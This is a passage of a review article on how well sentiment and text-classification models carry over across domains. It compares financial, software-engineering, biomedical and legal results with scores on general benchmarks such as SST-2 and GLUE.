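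In *FinEAS*, Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Kolm and colleagues (2021) trained models to reproduce the sentiment scores, from −1 to 1, that the financial data company RavenPack assigns to news headlines. Plain BERT did no better than an LSTM, an older type of network. On six months of headlines, BERT had a mean squared error of 0.2124 and the LSTM 0.2108. Their errors were also nearly equal on one and two years of headlines.

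But the researchers had frozen BERT, training only a final layer on top of it, while they trained the whole LSTM. Araci's experiments suggest how much freezing lowers accuracy. With only the final layer trained, FinBERT's accuracy on PhraseBank was 52%, below the 59% that always answering "neutral" would score. Accuracy rose to 81% when the last of its twelve main layers was also trained, and to 86% when all twelve were. The FinEAS result is therefore evidence against frozen BERT, but it is little evidence about BERT as people normally use it.

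FinEAS, the model built by Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues, starts from a copy of BERT that other researchers had trained further on entailment in ordinary English. Its error was 0.0556 when frozen and 0.0044 when fully trained. The fully trained model did better than Araci's FinBERT on the six-month and two-year data and slightly worse on the one-year data (0.0036 against 0.0034), although Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues report that it did better on all three. A general model can thus match a financial one on this task. They did not fully fine-tune plain BERT, so the comparison does not show how much the entailment training contributed.

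### Accuracy and company earnings

A sentiment model's agreement with sixteen annotators is of little use to a bank unless its scores also provide information about companies. In a July 2026 draft, Bisharat and Hean tested twelve models on both. Three were word lists or rule-based programs, five were BERT-type models adapted to finance, and four were small general-purpose language models with downloadable weights. The general-purpose models were not fine-tuned and received only an instruction to classify the text. In a supplementary test, Bisharat and Hean added Claude Opus 4.5, a larger commercial model that Anthropic has since replaced.

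The first test used the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences on which all annotators agreed. About 61% are neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" would be right that often.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Word list | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| VADER | Word list | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Loughran-McDonald | Financial word list | 64.3 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | General | 73.0 | 73.1 |
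| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | General | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | General | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| FinBERT-Tone | Financial | 91.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | General | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| FinBERT (Araci) | Financial | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| FinancialBERT | Financial | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa-Financial | Financial | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | Financial | 99.9 | 99.9 |

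The bottom rows are misleading because, as Bisharat and Hean warn, the last two models had trained on PhraseBank itself, as had Araci's FinBERT. Much of their lead may come from memorisation. The fair comparison is between the general models and FinBERT-Tone, which had not trained on PhraseBank. Qwen classified about nine more sentences correctly than FinBERT-Tone, but the difference is not significant by McNemar's test. Small general models can therefore match a specialised one on clear-cut sentences, though two of the four fell well short.

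Bisharat and Hean also call Claude and Qwen statistically tied, but this claim is less secure. Claude got about 34 more sentences right. That lead would be statistically insignificant only if Qwen was right on at least three quarters of the sentences Claude got wrong, and two strong models usually share more of their errors.

The second test used 221 quarterly earnings announcements made between 2022 and mid-2026 by 15 large US companies, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Walmart. The researchers computed a sentiment score for each press release and compared it with the earnings surprise (the percentage gap between the reported earnings per share and the analysts' forecast) and with the change in the share price by the end of the next trading day. They used Spearman's rank correlation because some surprises were very large, the largest over 3,000%.

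Scores from several of the financial models correlated positively and significantly with earnings surprises, and FinancialBERT's correlation was the strongest. Scores from Mistral and Llama also correlated positively, but with wider margins of error. The correlation was strongest for the largest surprises in either direction and much weaker when earnings were near the forecast. No model's scores, including Claude's, correlated significantly with the next day's return.

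Bisharat and Hean conclude that better classification does not translate into stronger economic relationships. Their results support the weaker conclusion that PhraseBank accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a model for economic research. Training on the test sentences inflated several of the accuracies, so the table's ranking is not reliable enough to compare with the economic results. FinancialBERT also ranked near the top on both accuracy and earnings surprises, so the two are not clearly unrelated.

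The finding about share prices is even weaker evidence about the models. With 221 announcements, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.2 or more, and any effect of wording on returns is probably smaller. Large US banks usually publish their results before the stock market opens, so investors react on the same day, and a measure that starts from that day's closing price misses the reaction. Investors also see the figures themselves, so even a model that reads the tone perfectly might add no further information. Finally, companies write their own press releases, and most of the neural models gave them an average score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, which leaves little variation in tone to explain differences in returns.

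### A film-review model on developers' questions

Lin and colleagues wanted to recommend software libraries by collecting opinions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. They chose the sentiment model in Stanford CoreNLP, which Socher and colleagues had trained on SST, because it accounts for how words combine. A program that adds up word scores would classify "I would not recommend this library, even though it is robust and fast" as positive.

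In one comparison, four general sentiment tools, including CoreNLP, disagreed with people's labels of developers' comments and with one another. The disagreement was large enough for studies of software teams to reach contradictory results depending on the tool. For example, if one tool rates slow-moving bug reports as negative and another rates them as neutral, a study could find that bad feeling delays repairs or that it doesn't, depending on which tool it used.

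So Lin and colleagues retrained the model on software text. Following SST's method, five of them labelled 1,500 Stack Overflow sentences and every phrase inside them. Two people labelled each phrase without seeing the surrounding text. This produced almost 40,000 labels and took about 90 hours. They then tested the original model, the retrained model and three other tools on the Stack Overflow sentences, 341 mobile app reviews and 926 Jira comments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

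| Tool | Source of its training data or word scores | Stack Overflow | App reviews | Jira |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiStrength | Social media | 69.5 | 62.5 | 77.1 |
| NLTK | Social media | 77.9 | 54.0 | 29.8 |
| SentiStrength-SE | Software text | 78.0 | 58.9 | 76.0 |
| CoreNLP, original | Film reviews | 40.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| CoreNLP, retrained | Stack Overflow | 75.9 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Always the most common label | – | 79.4 | 54.5 | 68.7 |

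No tool did better on Stack Overflow than always answering "neutral". The film-review model's precision and recall imply that it labelled about 840 of the 1,500 sentences negative, of which only about 150 were. Programmers post on the site because something does not work, and a model trained on reviews apparently classifies descriptions of problems as complaints. Retraining removed most of these false alarms, but the new model found only 19 of the 131 positive sentences and 65 of the 178 negative ones. Lin and colleagues judged this useless for a recommender and gave up their plan to build one.

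On app reviews, however, the film-review model was the best of the five. App reviews express users' satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and most contain no technical vocabulary. The model retrained on Stack Overflow came last, although app reviews are also about software. Retraining had biased it towards predicting neutral sentiment, and neutral sentences make up 79% of the Stack Overflow data but 7% of the app reviews.

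Tools made for software text have not removed the problem either. *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* uses several of these tools to repeat two earlier studies, one on sentiment in security discussions and one on how people write questions on Stack Overflow. Used off the shelf, the tools could lead to contradictory fine-grained results. The study suggests that a tool may need retraining for each platform.

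### Fine-tuned transformers on software text

Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and three of its successors on software datasets and improved macro-F1 by up to 35.6% over tools made for software engineering. Saifullah, Azmain and Hye (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering*, reprint the scores on three of these datasets and add results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without fine-tuning. Training used 70% of each dataset, and testing used the rest.

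| Model | GitHub, accuracy | Jira, accuracy | Stack Overflow, accuracy | Stack Overflow, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| XLNet | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| ALBERT | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, as supplied | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

On the Stack Overflow sentences, all of Lin and colleagues' tools did worse than always answering "neutral". BERT, fine-tuned on about 1,050 of these sentences, was 90% accurate. The gains for positive and negative sentences are less certain than the overall figure suggests, because the test portion has only about 40 positive sentences.

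The fine-tuned GPT's score of 13% looks like the result of a failed run, perhaps from a mistake in encoding the training file or the answers. Saifullah and colleagues attribute it to overfitting or to the difficulty of the dataset, but neither explanation is convincing. Four other models learned the task from the same examples, and the fine-tuned model did not recognise a single neutral sentence, though four in five are neutral. In their abstract, they contrast the two GPT scores as a lesson about fine-tuning, but one suspect run is not enough to support it.

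An improvement of "up to 35.6%" is the largest in a set of comparisons, and the typical gain is smaller. Uddin and colleagues tested five tools for software text and four BERT-type models on 17,581 sentences and documents from six datasets. RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.801, compared with 0.756 and 0.750 for the two best older tools, which were also trained on labelled examples. Adding the older tools' outputs to RoBERTa's input raised the score only to 0.805.

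Uddin and colleagues also read 153 cases in which one older tool was wrong and another right. The most common cause of the errors was missed context. On two of the six datasets, even their combined systems had F1 scores of only 0.3 to 0.5 for positive and negative text, and they think improvement there depends on reading the neighbouring sentences. For example, a developer who writes "that did it" may be thanking someone or reporting a crash, and a model given only that sentence cannot determine which.

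### Software-specific pretraining

Many technical words are missing from BERT's vocabulary, so it breaks "debug" into three fragments and the common abbreviation "jvm" into single letters. Von der Mosel, Trautsch and Herbold (2021), in *On the validity of pre-trained transformers for natural language processing*, tested whether pretraining on software text from the start helps. They built seBERT, a model as large as BERT-large, from 119 gigabytes of text from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Jira. They also tested BERToverflow, a smaller model that other researchers had pretrained on 152 million sentences from Stack Overflow.

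The specialised models learned the language of the field. For a missing word in a sentence about an issue-tracking product made by the company Atlassian, BERT predicted "it" and both software models predicted "Jira". But the specialised models did worse on sentences about other subjects. In a sentence describing the reticulated python as one of the few creatures that prey on humans, BERToverflow's top prediction for "creatures" was "languages".

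Von der Mosel and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on five tasks. The first is to decide whether a report describes a bug, and the second is to decide whether a programmer made a change to improve code quality. The other three are sentiment datasets. The table gives median F1 scores, with macro-F1 for sentiment. FastText is a simple classifier without pretraining.

| Task | fastText | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERToverflow | seBERT |
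|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Purpose of a change | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment: Stack Overflow | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment: API remarks | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment: GitHub | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Pretraining on software text raised scores for classifying the purpose of a software change by 6 to 9 points over BERT-base. It made almost no difference on two of the three sentiment datasets and added 3 or 4 points on the third, Stack Overflow. Von der Mosel and colleagues explain that developers praise and complain in ordinary English, while recognising a bug report takes knowledge of software. This explanation fits the results, but it is still a conjecture because it rests on only two tasks that need software knowledge and three sentiment datasets. The researchers also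 used the same training settings throughout, and better settings might have prevented BERT-large from sometimes giving the same answer to every example.

### Four causes of failure and what fine-tuning repaired

Specialised vocabulary explains why word lists fail on financial and software engineering text, but it explains much less about how BERT-type models perform. Plain BERT, fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled sentences, came within a few points of the specialised models on PhraseBank, AnalystTone and most of the software datasets. On FiQA, however, a model with financial pretraining and a financial vocabulary led BERT by 11 points. FiQA is the smallest of the financial datasets, and a model with few training examples may have to rely more on what it learned in pretraining.

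**A different definition of the label** is harder to see, because the model may understand every word and still give the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini had surely read plenty of software text in pretraining, but it scored only 0.72 on GitHub before fine-tuning on the dataset's own labels, and 0.93 afterwards. On the Jira comments, the unadapted model missed 46% of the negative ones. Judging by its scores, it called nearly all of these neutral, which is always wrong because the dataset has no neutral comments. Fine-tuning corrects this kind of error well, because the labelled examples show the model what the annotators meant. Even after fine-tuning, though, FinBERT did not always recognise that a shrinking loss is good news. Araci lists this as the model's most common type of mistake, which occurs when the sentence gives two figures and no word such as "increased".

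A difference in class balance can also limit a model's score on a new dataset. A model that learned from SST-2 to separate good news from bad perfectly, but could not predict "neutral", could score at most 40.5% on PhraseBank, where 28.1% of sentences are positive, 12.4% are negative and 59.4% are neutral. Retraining helps mainly by teaching a model how often to predict "neutral". When Lin and colleagues retrained the film-review model, it classified 645 more neutral sentences correctly, but it misclassified 84 negative and 26 positive sentences that it had classified correctly before.

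The balance of sentiment classes can also differ greatly between samples from one website. In three Stack Overflow datasets that Uddin and colleagues used, positive and negative items make up 21%, 42% and 62% of the total. A model tuned to one of them would give too many or too few neutral answers on the others. A neutral class can lower scores. On 926 Jira comments without neutral ones, BERT's macro-F1 was 0.98. On the larger collection they came from, which has 5,869 items and three classes, *BERT-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Batra, Punn and colleagues, 2021) reports F1 scores for BERT that average 0.84. The neutral class may not explain the whole gap, because the smaller set may also contain clearer cases.

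The shortage of labelled examples is the problem that pretraining fixed most completely. Araci's FinBERT reached about 80% accuracy on PhraseBank after fine-tuning on 250 examples, and beat the previous record after 500. The LSTM did worse with the entire training set of 3,101. Lin and colleagues trained a network with no pretraining on unlabelled text, using 1,350 sentences for each test and labels on every phrase. BERT succeeded on the same data with fewer sentences and no phrase labels. But models fine-tuned on a small dataset still do worse on rare classes. RoBERTa's F1 on the Stack Overflow sentences was 0.94 for neutral ones and 0.65 for positive ones.

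### The part played by SST-2 scores

These studies seldom compare models with different SST-2 scores, and most do not use film reviews. Araci, Yang and colleagues, and von der Mosel and colleagues all fine-tuned pretrained models on labelled text from the field. Their results show that what a model learns in general pretraining carries over to financial and software text, but not whether skill at judging film reviews does too, because these models were not fine-tuned on film reviews.

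Researchers sometimes treat a high score on SST-2 as evidence that a model will do well on specialized text. Batra and colleagues introduce BERT to software engineers by citing its score of 94.9 on SST-2, and go on to use BERT because of its "state-of-the-art potential". That score belongs to BERT-large, and they used BERT-base. Their systems did beat the older tools on developers' text, but the evidence that BERT was a good choice comes from that test rather than from the SST-2 score.

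Lin and colleagues' use of the original CoreNLP model is the only real test in this section of how well training on SST itself carries over to other text. The model scored 85.4% on SST-2. Without adaptation, it correctly classified 40% of Stack Overflow sentences, 68% of Jira comments and 70% of app reviews. Results from one model cannot show whether a higher SST-2 score would have helped, but the spread shows that a single score on film reviews is a poor guide to accuracy on text with a different purpose and a different share of neutral sentences.

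The four models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned allow a rough comparison between SST-2 scores and performance on software engineering text. Their developers reported scores of about 97 on SST-2's development set for ALBERT and RoBERTa, and 93 for BERT-large. On the Stack Overflow sentences, RoBERTa came first of the four and ALBERT last, 10 points of macro-F1 behind BERT. However, the SST-2 scores are for large versions of each model, and Zhang and colleagues may have used smaller ones. The rankings are also based on about 450 test sentences, and on GitHub and Jira the four models were within 3 points of one another.

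## Whether a higher general score predicts results in other domains

Someone choosing a model for court decisions or customer emails often has only its general scores, such as its SST-2 accuracy or its GLUE average. Researchers have tested in two ways how well these scores predict results on other kinds of text. Ranking studies score many models on a general test and on text from other domains, then compare the rankings. Pretraining studies keep a model's design and size fixed and change the text it learned from, which shows how much its results in a field depend on knowledge that a general test doesn't measure.

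### Falling scores and changing ranks

Suppose model A scores 95 on SST-2 and model B scores 92, and a company tries both on customer emails. If A gets 82 and B gets 79, both have dropped 13 points and make far more errors than their SST-2 scores suggested, but A is still the better choice. If A gets 79 and B gets 82, choosing by SST-2 score would have picked the worse model. A drop in scores matters to anyone who needs to know how many mistakes to expect, but only a change in the order undermines a choice based on the benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite one.

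Scores can also fall because the new text is harder. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on another kind. If a model trained on the second kind would score only 80 on it, ten of the fifteen lost points come from the harder text and five from the change of domain.

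Researchers collected data for seven tasks, using every domain for both training and testing so that differences in difficulty between domains cancel out in the average. On reviews of airlines and five kinds of product, RoBERTa-large averaged 95.8 in the domain it had trained on and 92.8 in the others. DeBERTa-large averaged 96.2 and 94.1. Changing domains itself therefore lowered these models' scores by two or three points on average, although in the worst case RoBERTa's score fell by 13.9.

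DeBERTa kept its lead over RoBERTa outside the training domain on sentiment and entailment. A third task, which SST-2 doesn't test, is to identify which feature of a product or service a sentence praises or criticises. On that task, both models scored more than 20 points lower outside the training domain, and RoBERTa went from leading by 1.3 points to trailing by 0.8.

### MNLI's other genres

GLUE includes a small test of performance across domains, because MNLI's mismatched test set uses genres absent from the training data, such as letters and face-to-face conversations. BERT-large scored 86.7 on the matched set and 85.9 on the mismatched set. Each set has nearly 10,000 pairs, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, and chance could explain the 0.8-point gap.

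Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, 2020) made the test harder by training on telephone conversations alone. They tested RoBERTa, two sizes of BERT and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on letters and face-to-face conversations. No model lost more than 2 points, three of the four did slightly better on letters, and the models ranked in the same order on all three genres.

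Results across MNLI's genres make models look more adaptable than they are, because only the first sentence in each pair comes from a different source in each genre. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences and brought the same habits to every genre, so a model that relies on those habits can do well on all of MNLI.

### Nineteen models on GLUE and GLUE-X

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a much wider change of text. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on eight GLUE tasks, all but WNLI, and tested them without further training on 15 other datasets. Models trained on SST-2 judged film reviews from IMDb, restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, and product reviews from Amazon and the shopping site Flipkart. Models trained on CoLA judged sentences from school English exams.

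The table gives the 19 models' average score on each task. Yang and colleagues plot the two sets of scores but do not report rank correlations, which can be calculated from their tables.

| Training task | Other text | GLUE development score | Score on other text | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mismatched genres, two other entailment sets | 85.9 | 73.7 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | Film, restaurant and product reviews | 93.8 | 91.1 | 0.94 |
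| QNLI | Questions about news articles | 91.7 | 78.3 | 0.92 |
| STS-B | Another sentence-similarity set | 85.1 | 72.9 | 0.91 |
| RTE | Science statements and HANS | 76.1 | 68.7 | 0.90 |
| CoLA | School English exams | 59.6 | 19.3 | 0.87 |
| QQP | News sentences and tweets | 89.5 | 69.1 | 0.72 |
| MRPC | Quora questions and tweets | 90.1 | 64.5 | 0.61 |

Scores fell on every task, but the models mostly kept their order, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the overall averages. The size of the drop on a task was a poor predictor of how much the ranking changed. Models lost two thirds of their score on CoLA but kept their ranks fairly well, while on MRPC they lost much less and changed places often.

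On MRPC, the smallest T5 model ranked 15th on GLUE's data but second on text from other domains, behind only the largest T5. ELECTRA-base fell from eighth to 17th. Yang and colleagues describe the two sets of MRPC scores as inversely correlated, but their tables show a weak positive correlation. The top eight models scored within 1.5 points of one another on MRPC's development data, so the original order was partly chance.

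SST-2 has the smallest drop in the table, 2.7 points on average, and one of the highest rank correlations. This is good evidence that SST-2 scores predict results on two-class sentiment in reviews. The evidence doesn't cover text with neutral sentences, because the other four datasets contain only reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable.

The high correlation also depends on the models' wide range of SST-2 scores, from 90.9 to 97.3. The order was much less reliable for models with similar scores. Of the 20 untied pairs that differed by half a point or less on SST-2, six swapped places on the other reviews. No pair more than 1.7 points apart did so. Half a point is close to the average gain that papers claimed on SST-2.

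For comparison, Yang and colleagues had people label 1,000 examples from each of the other datasets. People averaged 80.1 and the best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 74.6, although more than 20 single models had passed the human baseline on GLUE's leaderboard. Compared with their GLUE averages, ELECTRA-large dropped 14.6 points and people dropped only about 6, after removing WNLI from the human GLUE average of 87.1.

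The measured drop in human scores from GLUE to GLUE-X is probably too small, because GLUE's baseline came from crowdworkers with brief training, while the people tested for GLUE-X had a degree in English or a doctorate from an English-speaking country. The GLUE-X human scores on three tasks were also provisional. On sentiment, seven of the 19 models did better than the GLUE-X human score of 92.4.

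### Models that change places

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a smaller change, from critics' sentences in SST-2 to full-length reviews by ordinary viewers in IMDb. Ten models trained on SST-2 scored 2.8 to 9.5 points lower on IMDb, but their ranking stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91. BERT-large fell from 93.6 to 88.3, and RoBERTa from 95.6 to 92.8.

In the opposite direction, with training on IMDb and testing on SST-2, an LSTM and a classifier that only counts words reversed order. The LSTM scored 89.9 on IMDb, 4 points above the word counter, but on SST-2 it scored 63.7 and the word counter 78.3. RoBERTa and the two BERT models kept their order in both directions, so a reader who compared only those three would have chosen the best one.

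The ranking of BERT-type models can also change between domains. On STS-B, the similarity task, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on pairs of news headlines and tested them on pairs of sentences from news articles. On headlines, BERT-large's correlation with the human ratings was 88.3, slightly higher than BERT-base's 87.0. On the article sentences it was 63.6, well below BERT-base's 69.9. The order also reversed when they swapped the training and test data.

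A company may also need to know when a text is not a review. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models trained on SST-2 became less confident when given other text, such as newsgroup posts and picture captions. A confidence threshold strict enough to catch 95% of this other text would also have flagged 30.5% of SST-2 sentences with BERT-large and 43.0% with RoBERTa, although RoBERTa is more accurate on SST-2. On a second measure, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, the two models were about equal.

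### Why scores often rise together

In image recognition, models that do better on the original test usually also do better on new kinds of images. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots the two accuracies against each other for many models, and the points fall close to a line. The pattern held across model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificially altered images and for classifying tissue samples.

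Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, looked for the same pattern in text. They built a set of 20 datasets called BOSS, which covers five tasks and pairs one training dataset per task with three others. They varied the size of a model, the number of training steps, the number of examples and the share of parameters that training could change. The relation between the two scores took several forms:

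- In sentiment analysis, in finding names, and in most tests of toxic comments, scores in and out of domain rose together along a straight line. The line was less steep than one point for one point, so stronger models lost more.
- In question answering, scores on other text hardly moved at first and then rose quickly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model picks up shortcuts in the training data before it learns the task.
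- In entailment, scores on other text mostly fell and then rose. A model trained on MNLI may first learn to match words, which hurts it on pairs designed to defeat word matching, and later learn to look past them.
- On toxic comments altered to fool a model, scores fell as scores on the original comments rose, perhaps because better models relied more on cues that the alterations removed.

Some of these curves cover a narrow range of scores. On ANLI, an adversarial entailment set with three labels, every version scored between about 28% and 38%, and random guessing gives about 33%. The study also mixes barely trained models with fully trained ones. Barely trained models will do badly everywhere, so a rising line is unsurprising and doesn't show that two fully trained models will keep the same order in other domains.

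The drops in BOSS are large partly because Yuan and colleagues gave preference to datasets that caused severe drops. A T5-large model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9 on Amazon, 75.2 on SST with neutral sentences, 49.9 on tweets and 47.4 on the adversarial DynaSent. Yuan and colleagues also tested the model on IMDb and Yelp, where it scored 92.7 and 89.3, but left both datasets out of BOSS.

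*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data together with irrelevant features can turn the relation negative, so that the model with the higher score does worse elsewhere. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that pretrained ones coped worse with noisy data than older types did. This qualifies Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that pretrained models' scores drop less on new text, because real collections of text usually contain some noise.

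Random variation in training is another exception. The 100 copies of BERT, for example, scored almost alike on MNLI but very differently on HANS. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, reports a smaller effect. On eight of its datasets, the standard deviation between training runs averaged 2.6 points on the changed data and 2.0 points on data like the training data.

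On the Amazon reviews in *WILDS*, DistilBERT predicted star ratings with an average accuracy of 71.9%, but its accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 53.8%. The average can therefore hide a group of users for whom the model is wrong nearly half the time. Researchers sometimes cite this result as evidence about new domains, but the gap of 18.1 points measures differences between reviewers, and it was similar for reviewers the model had seen in training. The result also covers only one model, so it can't show whether a ranking of models holds in other domains.

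### Changing the text a model learned from

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining RoBERTa-base on text from one of four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned the original and adapted models on two classification tasks from each domain.

The gains from further pretraining on text from a task's own domain were uneven. F1 rose from about 63 to 75 on classifying why one research paper cites another, a task with fewer than 2,000 training examples. It rose by about 2 points on identifying how chemicals affect proteins, by under half a point on IMDb, and not at all on sorting news stories by topic. RoBERTa's original training data already included a lot of news and ordinary web text, so it had less to learn there. Further pretraining on an unrelated domain gave lower scores than pretraining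 on the matching one, so the extra training alone does not explain the gains.

General scores can mislead in biomedicine. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) introduced BLURB, a benchmark of 13 biomedical datasets, and PubMedBERT, a model trained from scratch on abstracts of medical papers with a vocabulary drawn from those abstracts. RoBERTa-base and BERT-base both averaged about 76 on BLURB. BioBERT, which is BERT with further training on biomedical papers, averaged about 80, and PubMedBERT about 81.

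In the GLUE-X experiments, RoBERTa-base averaged 85.3 on GLUE's development data and BERT-base averaged 82.1. This 3-point lead almost disappeared on biomedical text, where training on medical papers raised scores by 4 or 5 points. A hospital that used GLUE scores to choose between RoBERTa and BioBERT, which was trained on such papers, would probably have picked the weaker model for medical text.

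Later biomedical models have made it harder to tell where the gains come from. *MedicalBERT* (2025) compares its model with BERT, RoBERTa and three specialised models on 17 datasets, and attributes the model's better results to more relevant pretraining text and a biomedical vocabulary. BioBERT still led on three of the datasets for labelling words in a sentence. The paper suggests that MedicalBERT's shorter pretraining and different fine-tuning settings may explain some of its poorer results. Because the models differ in several ways at once, this comparison is weaker evidence about pretraining text than an experiment that changes only the text.

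Published comparisons also favour specialised models. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) lists many that beat general BERT in their own fields, including biomedicine, scientific papers and nuclear energy. Many of these results come from the developers of the winning model, who chose the tasks and had a strong incentive to tune their own model well.

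In *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), a study of legal text, Zheng, Guha and colleagues gave a specialised model and a general one the same amount of training, because the specialised model in such comparisons usually gets more. According to *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025), which reuses their models, one copy of BERT was trained for a million extra steps on Wikipedia and another for a million on 3.4 million US court decisions.

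Legal pretraining made little difference in recognising sentences that overrule an earlier case, a task on which much simpler classifiers already did well. It helped much more on CaseHOLD, in which a model reads part of a decision and chooses which of five statements describes the ruling in a cited case. The best legal model scored about 7 F1 points higher than the general model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that specialised pretraining helps when a task is both difficult and close to the pretraining text.

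Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2022) found the same unevenness in *LexGLUE*, a collection of seven legal datasets. Legal-BERT averaged about 80, and BERT and RoBERTa both averaged about 78, so RoBERTa's advantage on general benchmarks again disappeared. In sorting contract clauses by type, all the pretrained models scored within about a point of one another, and a classifier that counts words and phrases was close behind. Contract clauses are formulaic, so a few words are often enough to identify the type. Results on financial and software text varied similarly, from large gains on FiQA to almost none on two of the three software sentiment datasets.

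### Large general models against small trained ones

These pretraining studies compare models of roughly equal size. But since 2023, the usual alternative to a specialised model has been a much larger general model given only an instruction and perhaps a few examples. The larger model can score lower than the specialised one on the general test but higher in other domains.

Calderon and colleagues found that the ranking of models on reviews changed outside the training domain. Their best fine-tuned model, DeBERTa-large, scored 95.5 in the domain it was trained on, and GPT-4 with four examples scored 95.2. In other domains DeBERTa scored 91.7, while GPT-4 scored 94.7 with examples from a domain other than the one tested. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and two smaller models also beat DeBERTa there, although they had all trailed it in the original domain. On entailment, DeBERTa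 beat GPT-4 by 4 points in the original domain and by 3 points in other domains.

In BOSS, a fine-tuned T5 scored 90.9 on Amazon reviews, and GPT-3.5 scored 85.6 without being given any examples. GPT-3.5 led on tweets, 68.3 to 49.9, and on SST, 77.0 to 75.2. It also led by 27 points on DynaSent, but that test consists of sentences that misled models trained on reviews, so it is biased against the T5 model. GPT-3.5 did much worse than the fine-tuned model at finding names in legal documents, 30.3 against 48.0, even though the fine-tuned model had learned the task from Wikipedia.

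GPT-3.5 did worse in GLUE-X. With one example per label, it scored 95.9 on the other sentiment datasets, slightly above ELECTRA-large's 95.1, but its average over the eight tasks was 66.9. Yang and colleagues print ELECTRA's average as 69.7 in this comparison, but the eight task scores beside it average 74.7, so GPT-3.5 was nearly 8 points behind rather than 3. GPT-3.5 may also have seen some of these public datasets in pretraining, which would have raised its scores.

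More recent comparisons use real specialised text. *LegalBench-BR* (2026) tests how well models sort a Brazilian appeal court's decisions by area of law. BERTimbau, a BERT model for Portuguese, was 87.6% accurate after 30 minutes of fine-tuning that changed only 0.3% of its parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 65.7% and GPT-4o mini 60.0%. Both larger models tended to answer "civil law" by default and almost never recognised administrative cases.

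BERTimbau learned from general Portuguese text, so its lead is evidence for fine-tuning on labelled decisions, not for legal pretraining. Some of the lead may also come from the names of court chambers in the text. If a chamber hears only one type of case, its name reveals the answer, and a model can learn this from labelled examples. Claude Haiku helped produce the labels, so they may contain some of its mistakes. The two losing models were small and are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 could do much better.

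The comparison was closer on biomedical articles. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) tested several small and medium-sized open models and some commercial ones on 15 datasets. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model ranks the relevant articles above the others.

| Method | Average area under the curve |
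|---|---|
| Language models, instruction only | Above 0.4 |
| Language models with examples | Nearly 0.5 |
| Naive Bayes, which uses word frequencies | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-type models | 0.5 |
| Random forest, with tuning | 0.55 |

Given only a few examples, the language models did almost as well as methods trained on the full labelled data. The best result came from a random forest, which combines many decision trees and was in use long before BERT. Although the language models cost far more to run, their general language ability gave them no advantage on this task.

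Fine-tuning a small model on labelled examples has therefore remained competitive in these two comparisons. Studies from 2020 to 2022 repeatedly found a separate advantage from pretraining on text from the field among models of similar size, most clearly on difficult tasks with technical language or few labelled examples. The 2026 comparisons don't isolate this advantage. In finance, the small general model Qwen matched FinBERT-Tone on clear-cut sentences without any fine-tuning, which suggests that the advantage is shrinking.

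### What each kind of study can show

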